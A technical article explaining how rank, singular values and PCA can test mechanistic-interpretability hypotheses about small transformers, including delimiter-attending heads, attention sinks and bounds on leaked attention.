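# Using PCA to check mechanistic hypotheses about small transformers: rank, projections and their limits

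## Attention, rank and principal components: what the check needs

Principal component analysis (PCA), which Karl Pearson introduced in 1901, finds the directions along which a collection of vectors varies most. It is a standard way to compress data or plot it in two dimensions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, usually use it to plot the vectors inside a network. But some claims about how a network works also imply that certain of its vectors can occupy at most a certain number of dimensions. Anyone with access to the network can test such a claim by using PCA to count those dimensions.

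Transformers are the neural network design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols), keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and updates those vectors layer by layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token's vector separately.

### Mechanistic hypotheses and small models

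A mechanistic hypothesis is a specific claim about which internal steps a network uses to turn its input into its output. Saying that a network counts the ones inside each pair of brackets describes its behaviour but leaves those steps open. In *Contextual Counting*, Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences of 512 zeros, ones and square brackets. The brackets were delimiters, tokens that mark structure and carry no content. They marked off four regions, and the network had to report how many ones each region held. The researchers concluded that in their best model, each 1-token picks up the identity of its region by attending only to the brackets that precede it. This hypothesis specifies which tokens matter, in which layer, and what information they supply, so researchers can check its consequences. One consequence, which Golkar and colleagues point out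 before plotting the vectors with PCA, is that the 1-tokens' vectors after attention have rank two.

Much interpretability work has been harder to prove wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes up a complaint by Leavitt and Morcos that attention heatmaps and similar pictures build intuition without testing any claim. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation that a component supposedly performs, derive predictions from it, and choose tests on which competing explanations disagree. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) adds that researchers should fix numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that nobody can quietly weaken a claim after it fails to meet them. A dimension count suits this advice well because the hypothesis determines what number to expect.

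An older case shows the pattern without PCA. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) proposed that certain attention heads, called induction heads, look for an earlier copy of the current token, attend to the token that followed it, and make that token more likely as the next output. If so, the heads should work even on random tokens, where the usual statistics of language don't help. The team fed the model a random sequence repeated three times, and the heads attended where the hypothesis predicted. The hypothesis held up, but the first account of how the heads were connected was incomplete. After fixing a software bug, the team found that two of the induction heads also relied on another head that attends to the last several tokens.

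Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs, at a time when GPT-3 had 96 layers. In a one-layer model like this, a researcher can multiply the weight matrices together to get tables showing how strongly each token attends to every other token and what each token contributes when attended to. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues compared understanding the model this way to understanding a giant linear regression. The tables are smaller for toy tasks, which use fewer types of token. The best counting model has no positional encoding, so it gets no explicit signal of a token's position, and attention scores in its first layer depend only on the two tokens involved. All of those scores fit in a grid with one row and one column for each type of token.

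The main reason to try a dimension check on small models first is that their weights offer a separate way to find the answer. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) uses this advantage differently, comparing a trained transformer's learned weights and attention with a two-layer construction built by hand. The aim of completely explaining large models has lost support even among its backers. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from this aim towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

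### One attention head, step by step

Each position in the input has a vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding (the vector the model stores for that token), and every layer adds its output to it. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ when it reaches an attention layer. The layer contains one or more attention heads, each with its own weight matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. The notation comes from Elhage and colleagues, who leave out biases and layer normalisation to simplify the algebra.

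The head first decides where to look. It computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ for the token that receives information and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ for each token that might supply it. The dot product of query and key is a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights that a token gives sum to 1. In a causal transformer, the usual kind for generating text, a token gives weight only to itself and the tokens before it.

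Next comes what the head moves. Elhage and colleagues multiply each $x_j$ by $W_V$, average the results using the attention weights, and multiply the average by $W_O$. Both multiplications are linear, so applying $W_O$ before the averaging gives the same answer. It is convenient to do so and to define the value vector as

$$v_j = W_O W_V x_j ,$$

which is what the head would add to the residual stream if token $j$ got all the attention. (Elhage and colleagues use "value vector" for $W_V x_j$ alone.) The attention output at position $i$ is then the weighted average

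$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j ,$$

and the residual stream becomes $x_i + o_i$, plus the outputs of any other heads in the layer. Because heads simply add, a researcher can study one head's output without untangling it from the rest.

Suppose a token's attention scores for three candidates are 2, 1 and 0. Exponentiating gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the three value vectors are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, the attention output is $(0.755, 0.335)$. A token with different scores would get a different weighted average of the same three vectors.

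That last fact carries the whole method. A value vector depends only on the token that supplies it. The receiving token has a say over the proportions and over nothing else. Stack the attention outputs as the rows of a matrix $O$, the attention weights as the rows of $A$ and the value vectors as the rows of $V$, and the head's work reduces to

$$O = AV .$$

A product of two matrices never has a higher rank than either factor. So a hypothesis that restricts which value vectors enter the average also restricts how many dimensions the outputs can fill.

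The prediction concerns the rows $o_i$, so the choice of vectors for PCA matters. The updated residual stream $x_i + o_i$ also contains the earlier vector $x_i$, which may vary from token to token for reasons unrelated to the head.

### Rank, singular values and PCA

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its rows span. The rows $(1,2)$, $(2,4)$ and $(3,6)$ are all multiples of $(1,2)$, so their matrix has rank one. If the last row were $(3,5)$, the rank would be two.

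For measured data, the usual way to find the rank is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix $X$ as a sum of simple pieces:

$$X = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k w_k^\top , \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 .$$

The $w_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the same space as the rows. Each row's position along $w_k$ is its entry in $u_k$ multiplied by the singular value $\sigma_k$. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. In a trained network, rounding error and slight imperfections keep the small singular values from being exactly zero, so researchers often use an effective rank, a graded measure of how many directions carry most of the variance.

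PCA first computes the mean row $\bar{x}$ and subtracts it from every row, which is called centring. The SVD of the centred matrix then gives the principal components as its directions $w_k$, and the variance along component $k$ is $\sigma_k^2/(n-1)$ for $n$ rows. A two-dimensional PCA plot shows each row's position along the first two components. An equivalent method finds the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, as Kim and You (2023) explain in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*. The two methods agree in general only if the user centres the data before the SVD.

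**PCA subtracts the mean first, so the number of dimensions it finds can differ from the rank of the original data.** The rows $(3,1)$, $(3,2)$ and $(3,3)$ are not all multiples of one vector, so their rank is two. Subtracting their mean, $(3,2)$, leaves $(0,-1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which lie along one direction. The centred dimension, which is the number of independent directions left after centring, is therefore one. The counts differ because the three points sit on a line that misses the origin. Rank is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains both the points and the origin, while the centred dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the points, whether or not it contains the origin.

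The centred dimension is either the rank or the rank minus one. Each centred row is a linear combination of the original rows, so centring cannot add a new direction. It can remove at most one, because adding the mean back restores at most one.

An error of one dimension matters when the predicted limit is only two. Suppose a hypothesis allows rank two, and a standard PCA finds exactly two components with nonzero variance. The prediction seems to hold, but the matrix may have rank three, because the mean can add a third direction. This mistake is easy to make because covariance functions usually subtract the mean automatically, while a plain SVD routine does not.

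Skipping the centring step also changes the leading directions. In the example above, the first singular direction of the uncentred matrix is roughly $(0.82, 0.57)$, which is close to the direction of the mean and far from $(0,1)$, the only direction in which the points differ. It accounts for 97 per cent of the sum of squares, but that figure mostly reflects where the points are rather than how they vary, so it should not be read as explained variance. Kim and You find that a popular shortcut, discarding the first singular vector of uncentred data on the assumption that it captures the mean, works approximately under conditions that include a large mean. They compared PCA with an uncentred SVD on a classic dataset of four measurements from each of 150 iris flowers, and the two plots looked much alike although most points had moved. The shortcut may be adequate for a rough picture, but when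 counting dimensions it is safer to compute the rank and the centred dimension separately and compare each with its own prediction.

### What a limit on dimensions can show

If a hypothesis $H$ implies that a set of attention outputs has rank at most $k$, and the measured rank is higher, then $H$ is false as stated. This conclusion requires no further knowledge of the network, and it holds however well $H$ fits the model's behaviour.

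Softmax never returns an exact zero, so a token that attends "only" to delimiters still gives a little attention to every other unmasked token, and a strict rank count will include those small weights. A sensible version of $H$ therefore allows a tolerance, with nearly all of the attention going to the named tokens and whatever lies outside $k$ dimensions being correspondingly small. Researchers need to set that tolerance before they look at the singular values, for the reason given in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*; otherwise they can stretch the hypothesis to fit any spectrum.

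Staying within the limit is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on the alternatives. Let $E$ be the finding that the rank is at most $k$, and let $R$ be a rival explanation. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid R)} .$$

Since $H$ implies $E$, the numerator of the last fraction is 1. If the rival would also produce a rank of at most $k$ nine times in ten, the finding multiplies the odds in favour of $H$ by only about 1.1. If the rival would do so one time in twenty, the finding multiplies the odds by 20. The PCA plot doesn't show how often the rival would produce such a rank. A researcher has to work out what ranks other mechanisms would produce, or measure them with a null model, which is a randomised or untrained network in which the claimed mechanism is absent.

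The architecture itself limits the rank of a head's outputs. Every value vector passes through a bottleneck whose width is the head dimension, so the rank cannot exceed that dimension, whatever the head attends to. The models of Elhage and colleagues typically had heads of dimension 64 inside a residual stream of 768, so the measured rank could be far higher than a predicted rank of two. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer model with a head dimension of 4, where a measured rank of two is much less surprising. The number of vectors also limits rank. Two attention outputs have rank at most two under any hypothesis, so the sample must be considerably larger than the rank limit being tested.

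Even if the vectors stay within a limit that rival mechanisms would have broken, this shows only where the vectors lie, not whether later layers use them. Hu and colleagues distinguish between information that someone can decode from a network's vectors and information that the network uses, and they cite experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. In the counting model, the 1-tokens could carry a perfect label of their region in two dimensions while the decoder, the part of the model that produces the counts, did not use it. To rule that out, a researcher has to change the vectors and see whether the counts change.

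## Why tokens that attend only to delimiters have rank-two outputs

Suppose a mechanistic hypothesis says that, in one attention head, a certain group of tokens attends only to two delimiters, such as a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token and a separator. All other tokens then drop out of the weighted average, and the attention output of token $i$ in the group is

$$o_i = a_i v_1 + (1-a_i)\, v_2 ,$$

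where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the delimiters' value vectors and $a_i$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to BOS. The separator gets $1-a_i$ because a token's weights sum to 1. Every output is a combination of the same two vectors, so the matrix of outputs has rank at most two, whether the group contains ten tokens or ten thousand. The rank is exactly two if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are not multiples of each other and at least two tokens split their attention differently.

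The fact that the weights sum to 1 restricts the outputs further. The same equation, rearranged, is

$$o_i = v_2 + a_i (v_1 - v_2) ,$$

so as $a_i$ goes from 0 to 1, the output moves along a straight line from $v_2$ to $v_1$. If $\bar a$ is the average of the $a_i$, the mean output is $v_2 + \bar a (v_1 - v_2)$, and subtracting it leaves

$$o_i - \bar o = (a_i - \bar a)(v_1 - v_2) .$$

Each centred row is a multiple of one vector, so standard PCA finds one component. This prediction is stricter than rank two because the points must lie on a line segment rather than anywhere in a plane. The hypothesis also fixes the component's direction, $v_1 - v_2$, and its singular value, $\lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}$.

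A researcher who can read the attention weights can check directly whether they fall on the delimiters. The outputs are still worth checking, because even a small weight on a non-delimiter token can change the output a lot if that token has a large value vector.

The derivation requires $v_1$ and $v_2$ to be the same for every row of the matrix. This always holds within one input, since each delimiter has a single value vector in a given head, but it can fail when the rows come from many inputs. In a causal transformer, BOS can attend only to itself, so its value vector is the same for every input at every layer. A separator in the middle of the sequence starts with the same embedding each time, apart from any positional encoding, but by the second layer it may contain information from the tokens before it. Its value vector then differs between inputs, and each new input can add a direction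 to the outputs. The prediction is therefore most reliable in the first layer, or for one input at a time.

### A three-token example

Take the invented value vectors $v_1 = (2,0,0)$ and $v_2 = (0,2,0)$, and three tokens with $a = 0.1$, $0.5$ and $0.9$. Their outputs are the rows of

$$O = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 1.8 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1.8 & 0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of

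$$O^\top O = \begin{pmatrix} 4.28 & 1.72 & 0 \\ 1.72 & 4.28 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

which are $4.28 + 1.72 = 6$ along $(1,1,0)$, $4.28 - 1.72 = 2.56$ along $(1,-1,0)$, and 0. The singular values are therefore 2.45, 1.60 and 0, and the rank is two.

The mean row is $(1,1,0)$. Subtracting it leaves $(-0.8, 0.8, 0)$, $(0,0,0)$ and $(0.8, -0.8, 0)$, which are all multiples of $(1,-1,0)$, so the only nonzero singular value is 1.60. The formula also gives 1.60, the product of the distance between the value vectors (2.83) and the square root of the summed squared deviations of $a$ (0.566).

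The singular value 1.60 is the same before and after centring only because the example is symmetrical, with the mean perpendicular to $v_1 - v_2$. If the three weights were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the singular values would be 2.54 and 1.68 before centring, and 1.74 after it. Centring would still reduce the number of nonzero singular values from two to one.

A fourth token breaks the hypothesis if it gives 0.4 of its attention to each delimiter and 0.2 to a non-delimiter token with value vector $(0,0,2)$. Its output is $(0.8, 0.8, 0.4)$. Adding this output raises the matrix's rank to three, and the centred matrix has two nonzero singular values, 1.60 and 0.42. Two components in a standard PCA therefore count against the hypothesis, even though it allows a rank of two before centring.

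### More delimiters, more heads and a bias

With $k$ delimiters, each output is a weighted average of $k$ fixed vectors, so the rank is at most $k$. Subtracting the mean leaves combinations of the $k-1$ differences $v_1 - v_k, \dots, v_{k-1} - v_k$, so the centred dimension is at most $k-1$. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes how a head's output always lies in the convex hull of its value vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The hull is a segment for two delimiters, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four, unless the value vectors are affinely dependent.

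Here $k$ is the number of distinct value vectors, which may be smaller than the number of delimiters in the sequence. In the first layer of a network without positional encoding, a hundred identical separators share one value vector, so together they add only one to $k$.

With a single delimiter, the hull is a point, so all the tokens in the group receive the same vector. Their output matrix has rank at most one, and rank zero after centring. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) prove an approximate version in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. An attention sink is a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention from many others. If one sink receives nearly all the attention and its value vector is not negligible, the output matrix is close to the sink's column of attention weights multiplied by its value vector, which has rank one. They also point out that adding the same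 vector to every token leaves the centred variance of the residual stream unchanged. Standard PCA on the residual stream would therefore miss such an update.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) similarly splits the variation in a head's outputs by the token that supplies it. Each supplying token contributes a rank-one term, and the term from a token that many others attend to can dominate the total. The paper calls its matrix a covariance but does not subtract the mean over tokens. If every token gives a sink the same weight, the sink can therefore produce a large singular value in this analysis but none in standard PCA, which does subtract the mean.

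Several heads may attend to the same two delimiters, each with its own value vectors and its own split. Their outputs add, so if $a_i^h$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to BOS in head $h$, the total is

$$o_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} v_2^h + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_i^h \,(v_1^h - v_2^h) .$$

The first sum is the same for every token. The second is a combination of $H$ fixed differences, one per head. The centred outputs therefore span at most $H$ dimensions, and the constant can add one more, so the rank is at most $H+1$. Adding the rank limits of the separate heads would give $2H$, which is looser than necessary when there is more than one head. With four heads, for example, that limit would be eight instead of five. The same argument applies to $H$ heads with $k$ delimiters each.

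| What the tokens attend to | Rank at most | Centred dimension at most |
|---|---|---|
| One delimiter, one head | 1 | 0 |
| Two delimiters, one head | 2 | 1 |
| $k$ delimiters, one head | $k$ | $k-1$ |
| Two delimiters, $H$ heads | $H+1$ | $H$ |
| $k$ delimiters, $H$ heads | $H(k-1)+1$ | $H(k-1)$ |

*Into the Rabbit Hull* also proves the geometric counterpart for several heads. The possible outputs lie in the Minkowski sum of the heads' shapes, the set of points reached by adding one point from each shape. Two segments that point in different directions give a parallelogram. The outputs can fill it only if the two heads can split their attention independently. If both heads always split their attention in the same way, the outputs stay on a single segment. If one head's weight is always the square of the other's, the outputs trace a curve, and PCA finds two components even though one number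 determines every point. The centred dimension counts straight directions, so it can exceed the number of independent quantities that the heads transmit.

Many transformers also add a constant bias vector $b$ to the output of an attention layer. As Elhage and colleagues note, a model can reproduce a bias by adding a dimension that always equals one and folding the bias into the weight matrices. In the present case the attention weights sum to 1, so the bias merges into the value vectors:

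$$o_i + b = a_i (v_1 + b) + (1-a_i)(v_2 + b) .$$

Adding a bias still leaves two fixed vectors, so the rank limit stays at two before centring and one after. With several heads, the bias joins the constant term. If the attention weights did not have to sum to one, adding a constant could raise the limit from two to three. A bias can still raise the measured rank up to the limit. For example, if $v_2$ is zero, the outputs $a_i v_1$ have rank one, and adding a bias in another direction raises the rank to two. The centred dimension does not change, because subtracting the mean removes the bias. Subtracting the mean does not remove the effect of layer normalisation, which rescales each vector separately.

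### What the split can carry

Since every token in the group receives the same two vectors, its output can differ from another token's only through $a_i$. One head can therefore send each token one number between 0 and 1. The softmax formula from the previous section shows where the number comes from. With one copy of each delimiter,

$$a_i = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-q_i \cdot (k_1 - k_2)\big)} ,$$

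where $q_i$ is the token's query and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the delimiters' keys. The query is a linear function of the token's own residual stream, and the keys are fixed. So the head measures the residual stream along one direction, squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and writes it along $v_1 - v_2$. A single neuron with a sigmoid activation does the same. An attention head normally moves information between tokens, but this one only rewrites, in a new direction, something the token already had.

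The head can add new information if the available delimiters differ from token to token. In a causal transformer, a token before the separator must put all its attention weight on BOS, so the split can show whether the separator has appeared yet. If a delimiter repeats, the split can also depend on the number of copies, because several copies with the same score together get a larger share than one.

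The bracket-counting model of Golkar and colleagues illustrates this. It has no positional encoding, so every 1-token enters the first layer with the same vector and the same query, and only the brackets before it can change how it splits its attention between opening and closing brackets. A 1-token in the $r$th region has $r$ opening brackets and $r-1$ closing brackets before it. If it gives both kinds the same score, its total weight on opening brackets is $r/(2r-1)$, which is 1, 0.667, 0.600 and 0.571 for the four regions. The outputs are then four points on one segment, which are enough to label the four regions, although the last gap between them is less than a tenth of the first. Different scores would move the points along the segment but not off it.

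*Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) describes a similar use of BOS in RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers compute. Some of its programs count how many tokens meet a condition with a head that attends to those tokens and to BOS. If the head gives equal weight to BOS and $n$ matching tokens, BOS receives $1/(n+1)$ of the attention. BOS supplies a fixed signal scaled by that share, so a later step can recover $n$. The matching tokens need not be delimiters, so the rank-two limit does not automatically apply.

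A trained sorting network uses the BOS share in a related way. Qi and Zhong studied how tiny transformers sort lists of digits during a four-day machine learning bootcamp in January 2023. Their models had one layer, one head, no MLP, no normalisation, a residual stream of 56 dimensions and around 15,000 parameters. One of them used bidirectional attention, so each position could attend to both earlier and later tokens. It received one to ten digits between BOS and an end-of-sequence token and had to output them in sorted order, one digit per position. It sorted every list correctly in initial testing, and Qi and Zhong found only two failures in a million more lists.

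The model's method is unusual. For a list $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$ and output position $k$, counting from zero, Qi and Zhong found that the scores for the possible output digits $x$ roughly follow

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i} \min(0,\, a_i - x) + (k + 0.5)\,x ,$$

up to scale and shift. The digit with the highest score is the right answer. For the list 2, 7, the sum is flat up to $x = 2$, falls by 1 per step from there to 7, and then falls by 2 per step. At position 0 the second term adds 0.5 per step, so the score rises up to 2 and falls afterwards. At position 1 it adds 1.5 per step, and the peak moves to 7.

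In the network, the input digits supply the sum and BOS supplies the rising line. At most positions, the head attends almost equally to every digit from 0 to 8, while its attention to BOS relative to those digits grows almost linearly with output position. More attention to BOS raises the logits (scores) of larger digits relative to smaller ones. The split of attention between BOS and the list therefore encodes how far along the sorted list the network is, and a single number can select any of ten outputs by changing their relative logits.

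These tokens also attend to digits, so the limit for tokens that attend only to delimiters does not apply to them. The average of the digits' value vectors changes from list to list, so pooling many lists can add many directions. Within one list, the near-equal weights on digits 0 to 8 keep this average almost fixed. The model's outputs for a single list without any 9s should therefore lie close to a segment between that average and the value vector of BOS, except at position 0, where the head attends more to smaller digits. The algebra requires only two fixed vectors, either of which can be an average over many tokens if their relative weights stay the same.

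### Looking for such tokens in trained models

Apart from the counting model, few published small transformers have tokens that attend only to two delimiters. The models in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* seem promising candidates because their inputs contain two delimiters, BOS and MID, and they have no MLP or layer normalisation. They are trained on six-token sequences such as "BOS John Mary Mary MID John" and must predict the name after MID. There are six names and 60 possible sequences.

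MID is a delimiter, but it attends to names. With one head, it attends about equally to the two names in the first clause, and the model assigns each about 50 per cent probability. With two heads, the model solves the task perfectly. One head still attends almost equally to those two names. The other gives about half its attention to the repeated name and, averaged over all inputs, almost a quarter to each of the two earlier name positions. On any one input, it attends mostly to the repeated name and the other name. The first head's output lies mostly along the sum of the two name vectors and the second's mostly along their difference, so the wrong name cancels when the model adds the outputs. BOS is the only position certain to attend only to delimiters, because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself.

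These heads divide their attention between two tokens, but the tokens change from input to input. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, worked out the geometry of a similar case. They studied a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer that multiplies four-digit numbers with 100 per cent accuracy. It learned from worked solutions whose steps the training gradually removed, whereas the same architecture trained only on questions and answers got less than 1 per cent right. Its first-layer heads often attend only to a pair of digits, one from each number. If a head gives a fixed share $\alpha$ to digit $i$ of one number and the rest to digit $j$ of the other, its output is

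$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j ,$$

plus a small error, where $A_i$ and $B_j$ are the digits' value vectors. Here the split stays fixed and the vectors vary, the reverse of the delimiter case. If position has no effect, ten possible digits mean ten possible vectors, and the rank can reach ten with a centred dimension of nine. In three-dimensional PCA plots, Bai and colleagues found clusters for the values of one digit and, inside each cluster, a smaller arrangement of the same shape for the other. "Each token attends to two tokens" is therefore too weak a hypothesis to imply rank two. It has to say that the two value vectors are the same for the whole group.

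Trained models with a single delimiter are easier to find. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on sequences drawn from a vocabulary of 64 characters. Three of these, "t", "e" and the space, were always followed by a copy of the character before them. After the other 61, the next character followed ordinary letter statistics, which the MLP learned to handle without the attention head. Those 61 attend mainly to BOS, which has the smallest value vector of any token in the sequence the paper displays, so the head adds little to them.

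In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) shows that a simpler task forces this behaviour. The model must output the average of the tokens so far at a marked "trigger" token, and the zero vector everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that does this accurately enough must, with high probability, give almost all of its attention to BOS at every non-trigger position. Ran-Milo trained a one-head model on sequences of 16 tokens and tested it on 1,000 examples. At non-trigger positions, the weight on BOS was close to 1 and hardly varied. A version with ReLU attention instead of softmax, whose weights need not sum to 1, learned the task without attending to BOS.

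The single-delimiter rule predicts a rank of at most one for these tokens, but checking this with PCA would be a mistake, and the size of the outputs is a better test. The outputs have to be almost zero, and since BOS receives nearly all the attention, its value vector must be almost zero too. PCA would then describe the small errors that remain, and the share of variance in each component would not be evidence about the mechanism.

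Fesser and colleagues trained a small two-layer model in which the shared vector is large. Its task was to add a rotated copy of one chosen token to every position in the sequence. In the first layer, the tokens attended mostly to the chosen one, whose value vector was about as long as the others. That layer's outputs had a stable rank of about one, where stable rank is a version of effective rank equal to the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. This result holds only within a sequence, because the chosen token was a random vector that changed with each sequence. A matrix that pooled outputs from 100 sequences could have rank 100 if the model's dimensions allowed it.

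Groups that attend to two delimiters occur in larger models. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that separators in the language model BERT, whose inputs often contain two, give more than 90 per cent of their attention to themselves and each other. This looks like the two-delimiter case, but one input supplies only two such rows, too few to test whether the rank is limited to two. Pooling inputs would supply more rows, but beyond the first layer the separator vectors would also vary with the text.

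Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, come closest to a PCA check of this kind in a large model. They first describe a two-layer network that averages the numbers after a separator. In the limit they analyse, every number after the separator attends only to the separator in the first layer and receives the same large "tag", which the second layer uses to identify the numbers to average. The rank of the first layer's outputs could not confirm this account, because the value matrix they chose has rank one and puts every output on one line, whatever the tokens attend to.

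They then ran a prompt through Phi-3 Medium, a pretrained language model, and found a head in which later tokens attend to two different sinks. They projected that head's outputs onto their top two or three principal components and turned the coordinates into colours. Tokens with the same main sink had similar colours, and the same grouping appeared in the residual stream at layer 17. If the tokens attended only to the two sinks, their outputs would lie on one line segment, near one end or the other, and the first component would account for all the variance. Testing this would require measuring how much variance lies outside the first component, which the colours don't show.

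## What raises or bends the predicted rank in a real network

The ideal counts, two dimensions before centring and one after, assume that the tokens attend only to two delimiters, that the delimiters' value vectors never change, and that the researcher measures the head's output directly. In trained networks, one or more of these assumptions often fails, so an extra PCA component has several possible causes, and only some are evidence against the mechanistic hypothesis.

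### Leaked attention

Call the attention that softmax always gives to other tokens leaked attention, and write $\varepsilon_i$ for the amount that token $i$ leaks. With two delimiters, the attention output is

$$o_i = A_{i1} v_1 + A_{i2} v_2 + \sum_{j \ne 1,2} A_{ij} v_j ,$$

where the weights in the last sum add up to $\varepsilon_i$. Split each leaked value vector $v_j$ into a part that lies in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ and a part perpendicular to that plane. Only the perpendicular parts can move the output off the plane, and their total weight is $\varepsilon_i$. If the longest perpendicular part has length $M$, the output lies within $\varepsilon_i M$ of the plane.

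This also limits the third singular value, which equals the smallest error that any rank-two approximation of the output matrix can achieve. Moving every output to the nearest point in the plane gives one such approximation, and its error is at most the square root of the summed squared distances. So

$$\sigma_3 \le M \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2} .$$

In the three-token example from the previous section, suppose the middle token gives 0.05 of its attention to a content token with value vector $(0,0,4)$ and 0.475 to each delimiter. Its output changes from $(1,1,0)$ to $(0.95, 0.95, 0.2)$. The singular values, which were 2.45, 1.60 and 0, become 2.41, 1.60 and 0.17. The third is within its bound of $4 \times 0.05 = 0.20$.

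Fesser and colleagues prove a similar bound for a single sink: each output differs from a multiple of the sink's value vector by at most the leaked weight times the length of the longest value vector. Sui, Zhang and Tang (2026), in *Intrinsic Interaction Geometry Controls the Low-Rank Complexity of Softmax Attention*, define an approximate rank that doesn't depend on particular value vectors. It is the smallest rank of any matrix whose rows each differ from the corresponding row of the attention matrix by at most $\varepsilon$ in total absolute weight. It is also the smallest rank that reproduces the attention outputs to within $\varepsilon$ for every choice of value vectors no longer than 1. Deleting the leaked weights leaves a matrix with two nonzero columns, so if no token leaks more than $\varepsilon$, the approximate rank is at most two. The approximate rank is hard to compute exactly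 for trained heads, and Sui and colleagues mostly report lower and upper bounds.

**The bound tests the hypothesis only if the researcher chooses the permitted leak beforehand.** If the bound is computed from the measured weights and value vectors, it holds by algebra, and a violation would only indicate a bug, such as reading the wrong layer. But if the hypothesis allows each token to leak at most 1 per cent, a third singular value above $0.01\,M\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ tokens refutes it.

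Some leaks raise the centred dimension but not the rank. Suppose a token puts 0.4 of its attention on each delimiter and 0.2 on a token whose value vector is zero. Its output is $(0.8, 0.8, 0)$, which is in the plane spanned by $v_1$ and $v_2$ but off the line through them. The rank stays at two, while the centred dimension rises from one to two. For centred data, the second singular value is therefore at most $M'\sqrt{\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2}$, where $M'$ is the largest distance from a leaked value vector to that line. In the example with the 0.05 leak, this bound is 0.21 and the actual value is 0.17, so the second component accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance.

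Neither count detects a leak that is the same for every token. If every token gives 0.05 of its attention to the same content token, the outputs still lie on a line segment, but the segment has moved. Detecting this requires comparing the outputs with the actual $v_1$ and $v_2$, which can be computed from the weights and the delimiters' residual streams.

### How large the leak can be

Leaked attention tends to grow with the length of the input. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that each of $n$ tokens gets a weight of at least $e^{-\delta}/n$, where $\delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. The same reasoning gives a minimum leak. With two delimiters and $m$ other tokens,

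$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{m e^{-\delta}}{2 + m e^{-\delta}} .$$

Veličković and colleagues measured an average gap of 5.69 across the heads of the language model Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. With that gap, at least 1.7 per cent of the attention leaks when there are 10 other tokens, 14 per cent when there are 100, and 63 per cent when there are 1,000. The largest gap they measured in that model was 14.78, which lowers the minimum leak for 1,000 other tokens to 0.02 per cent.

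A head with fixed weights can therefore satisfy the hypothesis on short inputs and fail it on long ones, unless the number of delimiters grows too. Veličković and colleagues saw this kind of failure in a small one-head model that they trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp at those sizes, but it spread out as they kept doubling the set size.

Whether a leak matters also depends on the lengths of the value vectors. Fesser and colleagues trained a one-head model on sequences of 32 tokens, some of which needed almost no update from the head. Those tokens gave 99.29 per cent of their attention to a sink whose value vector had length 0.063, while ordinary value vectors had an average length of 7.872. The sink therefore adds a vector of length 0.063, and the remaining 0.71 per cent of the attention could add almost as much, up to 0.056, if the leaked value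 vectors have average length and point the same way.

Small sink vectors are common in larger models too. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the sink's value vector is typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as the others in the same head. In LLaMA and Mistral, the other value vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a median cosine of about 0.1, so leaks to different tokens should produce many small components. In Gemma the median cosine is about 0.4, so more of the leak should collect in a shared direction.

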